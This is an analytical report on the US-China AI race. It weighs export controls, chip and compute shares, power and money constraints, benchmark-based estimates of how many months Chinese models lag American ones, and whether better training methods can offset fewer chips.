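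In the late nineteenth century Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding says this was because Americans spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many more industries. In the 1980s many people expected Japan to overtake the United States, because it led in consumer electronics and important kinds of chips. It never did, which Ding attributes to the wider use of computers in the American economy. He argues that the deciding factor in both cases was a large supply of ordinary engineers who could put the technology to use, rather than a few brilliant inventors.

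Chan sees a similar emphasis on wide use in Chinese policy. He says Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, education and government services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. He writes that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and a race to general intelligence, but he thinks China is running several other races, including one to bring AI into robots, cars and other physical products. *Chinese tech firms deepen open source push amid AI pacing debate* (Jing, 2026) likewise describes Chinese companies pressing ahead with large-scale deployment while American executives discussed slowing down.

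Huawei board member Tao Jingwen compared AI to the steam engine in an August 2025 speech, translated in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. He said the opportunity lay in what the engine made possible in transport and industry. He also described an obstacle that fits Ding's theory well. In one year, Huawei's staff sent his department 1,680 proposals for using AI, more than its 3,400 people could take on.

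It is less clear that Ding's theory favours China. Ding himself found in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2023) that China was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy. Popular models also do not necessarily enrich the country that makes them. Chan counts it as a success for China that developers download Chinese open models more than American ones, and mentions that Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. By Ding's reasoning, much of the benefit of Airbnb's use of Qwen goes to Airbnb and the American economy.

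Using AI widely also takes chips for inference. Tao Jingwen said that daily use in China had grown about 300-fold, from 100 billion tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) in early 2024 to 30 trillion in August 2025. The controls did not stop that growth, though it might have been faster without them. Companies can do much of this work with older chips and smaller models. But Heim argues that compute determines how many "virtual employees" a country can run, and that argument applies most strongly to a country that wants AI in every factory and office.

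Ding's cases also unfolded over decades, while people who think chips are decisive expect AI to take over much of AI research within a few years. If they are right, the leader might gain a large advantage before other countries could adopt the technology widely. It might also keep its best models to itself. In 2026, according to the American Action Forum, the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models because of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A country that turned a short lead at the frontier into lasting economic or military power, even though its rivals used AI more widely, would be a serious exception to Ding's theory.

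### Something else may run short first

An AI developer needs chips, electricity to run them and money to pay for both. Roughly, the number of chips it can put to work is the smallest of three amounts:

chips in use = min(chips it can obtain, power available ÷ power per chip, money available ÷ cost per chip)

Suppose a developer can obtain one million chips and has enough electricity for three million and enough money for two million. It will run one million, and more electricity will not help. If it could obtain as many chips as it wanted, it would run two million, and money would become the limit. Chip supply therefore sets the limit only while chips are the scarcest input, and the scarcest input can differ between countries.

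Electricity has often been the bottleneck in the United States. Huang calls energy the key problem for American AI, according to Fortune (2026). China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, on Chan's figures. That is about 18 times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of that year, although most of the new capacity was wind and solar, which on average produce much less than their maximum.

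Huang goes further, saying that abundant energy "makes up for chips" because China can connect four or ten times as many older ones. Huawei's cloud business similarly describes its approach as trading space, bandwidth and energy for computing power. Cheap electricity does make inefficient chips affordable to run, but this plan requires manufacturing more of them. Huang replies that China has plenty of chipmaking capacity. He bases this partly on its strength in mainstream chips, which its factories can make without the advanced processes that AI chips need.

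A shortage of money is more likely to be holding Chinese developers back than a shortage of chips. According to *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI together bring in about $2 billion a year, against more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. That 50-to-one gap is far larger than the gap between American and Chinese stocks of chips. The three companies also lack the other income that Alibaba and Tencent have. But the two shortages are hard to separate, because a company without enough chips cannot serve many paying customers.

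Talent and data support this argument less than people often suppose. McGuire, Huang and Liang all think China has excellent researchers, and the American Action Forum says it also has advantages in data. These strengths make it more likely that chips are what China lacks. To show that chips matter less for China, one would have to find a Chinese developer that could buy all the advanced chips it wanted but, for some other reason, bought far fewer than American developers.

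### Where the arguments conflict

If better methods easily made up for missing chips, Chinese developers would have little reason to buy large numbers of inferior ones from Huawei. Export controls would then do little to slow Chinese AI, but also little to help Huawei. If the controls have given Huawei a large market, it is because Chinese developers badly need chips and cannot get better ones. Patel asked Huang how Nvidia's chips could be good enough to win back the Chinese market if China would do just as well without them. Huang answered that people without a better choice take the only one they have. That explains why they buy from Huawei, but it also implies that they would be better off with Nvidia.

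Chan avoids the contradiction by separating the short term from the long term. He thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI by making large-scale compute harder to get, but may speed up the development of Chinese chips over the medium and long term. Events in November 2026 fit this view. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that after new American rules on chips and overseas data centres, Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, while China pushed harder for self-reliance.

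Chan thinks the controls gain time now but lead to a stronger competitor later. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on when AI will matter most. Patel thinks the next few years are critical because models are becoming able to carry out serious cyberattacks. People who expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, have more reason to worry about the stronger competitor.

### Who gains from each claim

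Nvidia would profit if governments accepted Huang's argument. Its licensed H200 shipments to customers in China made up less than 1% of its data centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, but Huang has described China as a $50 billion market. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him at a December 2026 hearing of spending years boosting profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Easing the American power shortage, as Huang urges, would also help Nvidia, because its customers cannot install chips they have no electricity to run.

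Jensen Huang has argued for years that selling chips to China will help the US (ABC News, 2026).

Chinese companies that sell chips and those that buy them disagree about how much a lack of computing power still holds them back. Tao Jingwen said in 2025 that Huawei and other Chinese hardware companies should already be able to largely overcome the American restrictions, which is what Huawei wants its customers to believe. Liang and Yan, who need the chips, said in 2026 that compute was still their main constraint. They also had an interest in what they said, since Liang was speaking to investors and Yan was explaining the shortcomings of a new product. But either could have tried to impress their audience by claiming to need fewer chips.

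Export controls could help the American developers that support them, such as Anthropic, by weakening Chinese rivals and, when chips are scarce, by leaving more of Nvidia's supply for American buyers. Mueller accuses a few big American companies of lobbying for the controls as protection from foreign competition. Other developers that favour the controls may have kept quiet. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* suggests that some fear Huang would give them fewer chips if they spoke out, though he denies he would.

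### Questions that would settle the dispute

People who think chips decide the race and people who think other things matter more disagree on these questions of fact:

- How far behind the best American models are the best Chinese ones, and does the gap grow as the gap in compute grows?
- Do Chinese developers get more out of each chip than American ones, or do both soon use the same methods?
- How much of China's progress comes from its own methods, and how much from distillation and from smuggled or rented chips?
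- Can the United States and its allies keep Chinese developers from using advanced chips, including chips in other countries?
- How many AI chips can Chinese companies make, and do they lack customers or machines?
- Would Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips in large numbers if both governments let them?
- Which runs short first in each country: chips, electricity or money?
- How much compute does a country need to use AI throughout its economy, and will older chips do?
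- Can a lead of a few months at the frontier bring a lasting advantage, or do the gains come over decades as people learn to use the technology?

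## How far apart the United States and China are in chips and in models

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and most of the careful estimates for 2026 put its best models four to nine months ahead. Both figures are uncertain. Trade and sales records miss some of the chips that Chinese developers use. The measured lag in models depends so much on the choice of tests that estimates for one Chinese model, Kimi K3, ranged from a couple of weeks to six months.

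### The gap in chips

Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so customs records can show where most of the chips go next. Epoch AI combined these records with an estimate of the chips China makes for itself, and calculated its October 2026 shares of 72% for the United States and about 10% for China.

The American share was still rising, and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's findings (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18% of AI chips but only 10% of the compute, so its average AI chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

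Six months earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) had instead estimated how many chips each designer had sold and divided them among the buyers, using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and evidence from large data centres. By this estimate, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Google alone owned about 25%.

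Smuggling probably explains why one estimate is twice the other, since the ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Chinese production does not explain the difference, because both estimates include Huawei's chips. The ownership estimate of 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 is roughly 900,000 H100e. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled by then would bring China's share to about 9%. If customs records include most of those chips, smuggling would explain nearly all of the difference.

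The two methods also count different things. The ownership estimate counts a chip that a Chinese company owns in Singapore as China's, while the customs estimate counts it as Singapore's. The customs estimate also runs into 2026.

The true Chinese share could be higher than either figure. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. That is about 5% of the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025, though a smaller share of today's. Neither of Epoch AI's estimates counts the computing power that Chinese developers rent abroad as China's. However, rated speed overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, which makes China's share look larger than it is. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China only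 by that measure.

The ratio is about seven to one in the customs figures and about fourteen to one in the ownership figures, even counting only the five largest American owners. Seven to one is probably the better comparison of the countries, because smuggled chips work as well as legal ones for training models. The ratio between individual sites can be larger. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

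### How test scores become months

A lag in months is the time between one country's reaching a level of ability and the other's matching it. No single test measures general ability, so evaluators combine many, usually with a method from school examinations called item response theory. In its simplest version, the chance that model i solves task j is:

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

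θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has an even chance. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results at once, so a model earns more for solving tasks that defeat most others, and models can be compared even if they took different tests.

Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models lag behind American ones with its own index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The lag on a given day is the time since the best American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model. Scores within one point count as equal.

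The measured lag between Chinese and American models depends on which American model it is counted from. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level by 18 November 2025, with 153.5, so K2.6 was five months behind by Epoch AI's rule. Counting from OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored nearly as high in August 2025, at 150.0, gives a lag of more than eight months. Any measure of the lag involves such a choice, because developers release a new best model only every few months.

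The scores are also uncertain. K2.6's score has an interval of 148 to 159. GPT-5.5, which had the best American score that spring apart from GPT-5.5 Pro, has an interval of 155 to 166. Some of that error probably affects all models alike and matters less when comparing them, but differences of a month or two between published estimates of the lag mean very little.

The usual measure of the gap is how long ago American models passed the level Chinese models have now reached. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap, and calls the time Chinese models will need to reach the present American level the forward-looking gap. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same steady rate. If American models make a sudden jump, the backward-looking gap hardly changes, because it doesn't depend on how far ahead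 they are now.

### The lag up to the spring of 2026

From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The lag ranged from four months to fourteen, and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, fourteen months after GPT-4's release. By the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released that April.

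In 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight ECI points, according to Epoch AI. This is close to a comparison of China and the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones do not. OpenAI took more than eight months to improve by roughly the same eight points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The same difference in ability can therefore look like a short lag or a long one, depending on when the American models made their big gains.

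The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in April and judged it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 looked about level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were two months old, but DeepSeek estimated that it trailed the frontier by three to six months.

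Three benchmarks account for most of the difference between V4 and the leading American model:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Breaking into software | 71% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 90% |
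| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 81% | 74% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |

On the three benchmarks not shown here, the gap was five points or less. CAISI weights five subjects equally, but cyber skills and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each. The top three rows therefore make up half of the overall score, and the lag would have been shorter with different weights.

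PortBench is also CAISI's own benchmark, and outsiders cannot inspect it, which is a fair objection when one side in a contest runs the test. But PortBench carries only a tenth of the weight, and V4 did about as badly on ARC-AGI-2, which comes from an independent foundation. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. Eight months is probably a reasonable estimate of the gap on difficult, unfamiliar tasks, but too long for questions that V4 answers as well as any other model.

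### Kimi K3 and after

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, at the time by far the largest open-weight model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took it as proof that China could close the gap quickly, though it said American models then in development might regain some of the lead. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks and cited Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of six to eight months. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* more cautiously suggested three to five months.

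The estimate in weeks comes from the launch dates of the only two models that scored higher than K3 on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had launched a week before K3, and Anthropic's Fable 5 had launched 37 days before it. But K3 had not matched either model, so its lag could be longer than those gaps. scaling01 estimated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months by comparing K3 with the American models that scored just above and below it, and 2.9 months by comparing longer trends.

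K3 was further behind on the ECI. scaling01 used Epoch AI's first results and Moonshot's own to work out a preliminary score of 155.5, which put K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, or 6.1 by the trend. thezvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that a preliminary score like this falls exactly on the line that Chinese models were already following, so K3 was a good model that arrived on schedule.

If the July trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI.

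A week after the announcement, the British and American governments' evaluators, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint test of K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers 41 recent security flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The most serious outcome is that an attacker can run any code on the victim's computer. The best American models achieved this on 20 of the flaws on average, and K3 on none.

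The evaluators also had K3 attack a simulated company network, in a sequence of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models finished it in six and seven.

The test was small, and nobody was defending the network. The evaluators also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' capabilities rather than what customers can get them to do. Even so, zero out of 41 against 20 is hard to reconcile with a lag of a few weeks. The gap matters because people who think a short lead is valuable usually have cyberattacks in mind.

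News reports since then have differed on whether China is catching up. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap had fallen to about 3%, the lowest on record. At the end of November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. Liang had already put the lag at 6 to 18 months in July.

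### Why the measures disagree

Developers can prepare a model for public tests by training it on similar problems, and the test questions may also turn up in its training data. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested cyber skills, chemistry, biology or the handling of very long documents. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2.

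The Artificial Analysis index similarly gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, and scaling01 treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness. K3 may really have been two or three months behind for ordinary office work and much further behind at finding a new way to break into a well-built program.

User votes also make the follower look closer to the leader than it is. On a leaderboard where people compare two answers without knowing which model wrote them, Stanford HAI found the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. Most people's questions are easy enough for both models, so the votes depend largely on style. The percentage is also hard to interpret. If the leaderboard uses ratings like those in chess, with the top models near 1,500, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and users would prefer the American model about 56% of the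 time.

Percentage scores on ordinary tests also make strong models look closer than they are. GPT-5.5 scored 96% on GPQA-Diamond and DeepSeek V4 scored 90%, so V4 made two and a half times as many mistakes. As both countries' models approach full marks, the percentage gap has to shrink even if the lag stays the same. This may partly explain why Bloomberg Intelligence's estimates of the gap fell from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year to 9% in May and 6% in June, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Stanford HAI's 2.7% figure comes from the same year as Bloomberg's 10 to 15% average, so the two cannot be measuring the same thing.

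These comparisons use only models that are publicly available or have at least been announced. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the company didn't announce it until 7 April. It put Fable 5, which is about as capable, on general sale in June, so its staff had a model of that level three and a half months before most customers did. Chinese developers also have unreleased models, but scaling01 thinks American companies test theirs more thoroughly for safety, which might add a month to China's true lag.

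The lag between American and Chinese release dates is the right measure of the gap in what customers and foreign governments can buy. For a race to automate AI research, it matters more when a developer's own staff get the model, and outsiders don't reliably know that date.

Using a converted score for Mythos Preview, scaling01 estimated that the Chinese trend would reach that model's level in March 2027, eleven months after its announcement. Moonshot and Zhipu are the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, and their separate trends were projected to reach that level in late December 2026, just under nine months after the announcement. These forward-looking gaps are nearly twice as long as the backward-looking gap for K3 because Mythos Preview was such a large advance.

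### Whether the chip gap predicts the model gap

The formula t = ln(R) / ln(g) converts a ratio of compute, R, into a lag in years, where g is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. Strictly, R should compare the two countries' largest training runs, not their stocks of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released that September, took 1.5 × 10²⁵, which gives a ratio of 33. But GPT-5, which scored higher than Grok 4, took only about 4.4 times as much compute as Qwen3-Max. Epoch AI labels all three estimates speculative.

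| Measure of the chip gap | R | Lag if g = 12 | Lag if g = 50 | Lag if g = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max | 4.4 | 7 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| Compute located in each country | 7 | 9 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| Compute owned by companies | 14 | 13 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| Training compute, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max | 33 | 17 months | 11 months | 8 months |

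The middle of the table fits the measured lags well. Suppose training compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as fast as the world's stock of AI compute, and software improves tenfold a year. Then g is 33, and the predicted lag for a sevenfold gap in chips is seven months, the same as Epoch AI's average.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the table's entries run from 3 months to 17, all from defensible inputs, and almost any lag that evaluators were likely to find would have matched one of them. The measurements do count against two extreme views. Chinese models are not well over a year behind, as they should be if compute mattered as much as the bottom left corner of the table implies. But there has been a steady lag since 2023, which there should not be if compute did not matter at all and everything else were equal.

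We would also expect a lag of about seven months if Chinese developers mainly imitated American models and took about that long to do it. The lag would then stay much the same however many chips they had. We can therefore distinguish imitation from a shortage of chips only when the ratio of American to Chinese chips changes. Even if chips do explain the lag, doubling that ratio should add only two or three months, which is within the disagreement between the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index for a single model.

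The history counts slightly against the view that chips set the pace of AI development. On the ECI, China's lag shrank from 14 months in May 2024 to about 5 in July 2026, while the share of compute that Chinese companies owned was falling. Something other than the number of chips must have shortened the lag. Chinese developers may have started late and caught up on what was already public, or put more of their chips into their best models. They may also have found better methods or learned more from American models. scaling01 found that the leading Chinese developers improved faster than the American ones on the Artificial Analysis index from the autumn of 2025. Possible reasons scaling01 gives include distillation, tests that are easy to train for, and the fact that following is easier than leading.

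Google owns computing power equal to about 5 million H100 chips, more than twice China's total by most estimates, yet in July its models ranked behind the best Chinese ones on the Artificial Analysis index. This shows that owning more chips is not enough to have better models. It does not show that compute is unimportant, because Google uses many of its chips for other products and rents others to customers such as Anthropic.

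tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's capabilities into two parts. One part is homegrown and comes from Chinese chips, talent and data. The other comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, training tasks bought from American suppliers and help from American models. Their concern is what would happen if American companies slowed down. If most of China's progress were homegrown, Chinese developers would soon overtake them. If most of it came from the United States, the Chinese models would slow down as well.

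Distillation could also make the formula match the measured lag by accident. If China's chips alone would leave it a year behind and distillation cuts that by five months, the measured lag would be seven months, which is what the formula predicts for a sevenfold chip gap.

A sudden change in China's access to chips, with everything else held constant, would be much better evidence than any of these comparisons. If the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to say whether the American rules of November 2026 on chips and overseas data centres were responsible, because Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation as well as export controls among the pressures on Chinese developers.

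## Whether better methods can make up for fewer chips

Better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability several-fold every year. They close the gap between two countries only if the country with fewer chips benefits more from them or gets them first.

### How fast methods improve

Nobody can observe progress in methods directly, so researchers measure the part of AI progress that compute does not explain. One approach picks a level of capability and finds, for each year, the least compute with which anyone reached it. Each line usually rests on a handful of models, and Epoch AI's Anson Ho found some steep enough to imply a 30,000-fold gain in a year. The other approach fits an equation to many models at once:

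capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The term b stands for the quality of the methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts k at 0.168 and finds that b rises by 0.297 a year. To match one year of that improvement with compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Other reasonable ways of fitting the data give anything from no gain to a 50-fold gain. Ho's own best guess of tenfold a year is within that range.

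Ho doubts that clever algorithms explain all of this. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are not that different. He suspects that much of the gain came from better training data.

The newest estimate, which comes from an experiment rather than a fit to released models, supports him. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired published model recipes with public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. (Patel is the podcaster who interviewed Huang.) Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The combined gain was only 1.57 times a year.

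This estimate is much lower than the others, partly because the experiment covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress. The largest models in the experiment also took 10¹⁹ operations to train, a millionth or less of a frontier run, and some methods may only help at larger scales.

### Whether methods need scale to work

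In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed recent inventions from small models and measured how much more compute training then took. Multiplying the inventions' separate gains gave a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, but the inventions together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. Even with published estimates added for inventions they couldn't test, the total was less than 100-fold.

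They then trained models of several sizes using the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and the LSTM, which the Transformer replaced after 2017. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at the weaker of two performance levels and 29 times as efficient at the stronger one. Extending the curves to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain for an early Transformer. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text adds another 3.7-fold gain, and this rule also matters more at large scales. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the team could reconstruct.

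Two scaling curves with different exponents produce this pattern. Suppose that the avoidable error is A × C^(−α) with the old method and B × C^(−β) with the new one, where C is training compute and β is larger than α. Setting the errors equal shows how much compute the old method would need to match the new one, and dividing that by C gives the efficiency gain:

gain = (A/B)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

The gain therefore grows with compute. Epoch AI used the team's results to put it at 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, which means it rises roughly as compute to the power of 0.4. At that rate, a company with 10,000 times the compute of a university laboratory gets 40 times the benefit from the new method. A country with a seventh of its rival's compute has a much smaller handicap than the university, but still a real one, because it gets a little under half the benefit its rival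 does.

A follower whose compute stopped growing would suffer more. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer stuck at 10¹⁶ operations would have gained about 20-fold from better methods in a decade, less than from better chips. The formula that converts a compute ratio into a lag assumes that software progress reaches everyone equally. If part of that progress reaches only developers who keep scaling up, a country cut off from new chips will fall behind faster than the formula predicts.

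There is little evidence for this at the scales that matter. Ho points out that the team extrapolated results from below 10¹⁸ operations across about five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that causation may also be reversed, with developers finding methods suited to large scales because they were scaling up. Researchers with few chips might have found different methods.

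OpenAI's GPT-5 is a recent example of large gains without more training compute. It scored 12 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released just over five months earlier. That is most of a year's progress at the recent rate, yet Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train, because OpenAI focused on reinforcement learning on a smaller model. However, OpenAI had plenty of chips for the experiments that led to GPT-5.

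### What it takes to find a better method

Inventing a method can take little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 inventions behind two leading open models of 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He added up the compute used in the experiments that each original paper reported. The Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight GPUs. A quarter of the inventions took almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and could be checked without training a whole model. A team with eight H100s could have developed about half of the 36.

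Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow the search for better methods in rival countries. The compute used to develop a typical new method has been growing 2.5-fold a year. Even if this continues, developing a typical one in 2028 will take hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and China already has more than a thousand times that much.

His method counts only published experiments, so it misses failed ideas and most of the later work of checking that a good idea still helps in a large model. Those checks may be the most expensive part of the research. If the most valuable methods look unremarkable in small models, as Gundlach and colleagues think, a developer has to try many methods in large models to find them. This would explain why developers with few chips still spend more on experiments than on their final training runs.

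China might make up for missing chips with more researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate how easily one can replace the other. They describe research effort F as a combination of research compute K and labour L:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

γ is the weight on compute. σ, the elasticity of substitution, is high if researchers can easily stand in for chips and zero if each needs a fixed amount of the other. Suppose that γ is 0.5 and that the follower has a seventh of the leader's research compute but four times its researchers. If σ is 2.58, the follower's research effort is about 1.6 times the leader's. If σ is close to zero, it is a seventh.

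Whitfill and Wu estimated both of these values of σ from the same data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and chips between 2014 and 2024, as computation became cheaper relative to salaries. They got 2.58 when they treated all research compute alike. They got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest current models.

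The second result follows largely from an assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year. That fixes the number of near-frontier experiments each company can run, so the data cannot show companies replacing experiments with staff. The first estimate depends on the same assumption, and the study has only 27 observations. It is most useful for showing how much the answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

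### When a better method closes the gap

Suppose the leader has 70 units of compute and the follower has 10. If a new method halves the compute needed for every task and both adopt it, they have the equivalent of 140 and 20. The leader still has seven times as much, and its lead in months is unchanged.

If the follower finds a method worth a threefold gain and keeps it secret, it has the equivalent of 30 units of compute to the leader's 70. The leader's advantage falls from 7-fold to 2.3-fold. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the follower's lag shrinks from about nine months to four. To catch up fully, the follower would need methods seven times as efficient as the leader's. It would have to stay ten months ahead in methods if they improve tenfold a year, or 21 months ahead if they improve threefold a year.

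Few developers keep a secret that long. Epoch AI notes that academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Chinese developers publish more about their methods than American ones do, so secrecy probably helps the Americans more at present.

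A shared method can help the follower when capability beyond a certain level isn't useful. Suppose a task takes 15 units of compute. At first only the leader can do it, but once the method halves the requirement, both can. Better methods therefore make it harder to keep a particular capability, such as a certain level of skill at cyberattacks, from a rival, even if the rival remains just as far behind the best model. Huang's claim that China already has enough compute makes sense for tasks like this, but not for a contest in which more capability is always worth having.

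### How DeepSeek and Moonshot save compute

DeepSeek trained V3, its December 2024 model, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek's technical report gives a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about eight weeks on those chips. At the report's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to the widely quoted $5.6 million. The report says this excludes earlier research and experiments. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that the final run may use a fifth or less of all the compute that goes into a model. If this was true of V3, the compute cost at least $28 million, not counting salaries.

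V3 takes little compute to train partly because it is sparse. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. V3 therefore takes about an eighteenth of the compute that a model of the same size would need if it used all its parameters for every token. But a model that uses all its parameters could be much smaller and still match V3's quality. Gundlach and colleagues compare models of equal quality and take the saving from mixture-of-experts designs like V3's to be only about twofold.

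DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. This is faster and saves memory, though engineers have to stop the rounding errors from building up. American developers can use both techniques too.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training its V3 model further with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that o1, which OpenAI had released in full a month earlier, took ten times as many. R1 scored three points lower than o1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). DeepSeek's engineering was impressive, but the company also knew from OpenAI's example that the approach would work.

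V4, which DeepSeek previewed in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters and can take in a million tokens of text with a fraction of the compute V3 would have needed. DeepSeek designed it to run on Huawei's chips but did not say which chips it was trained on, as McGuire points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). American officials say it was trained on smuggled Nvidia Blackwells. McGuire sees V4 as a sign that Chinese developers are largely keeping pace with American gains in efficiency rather than exceeding them.

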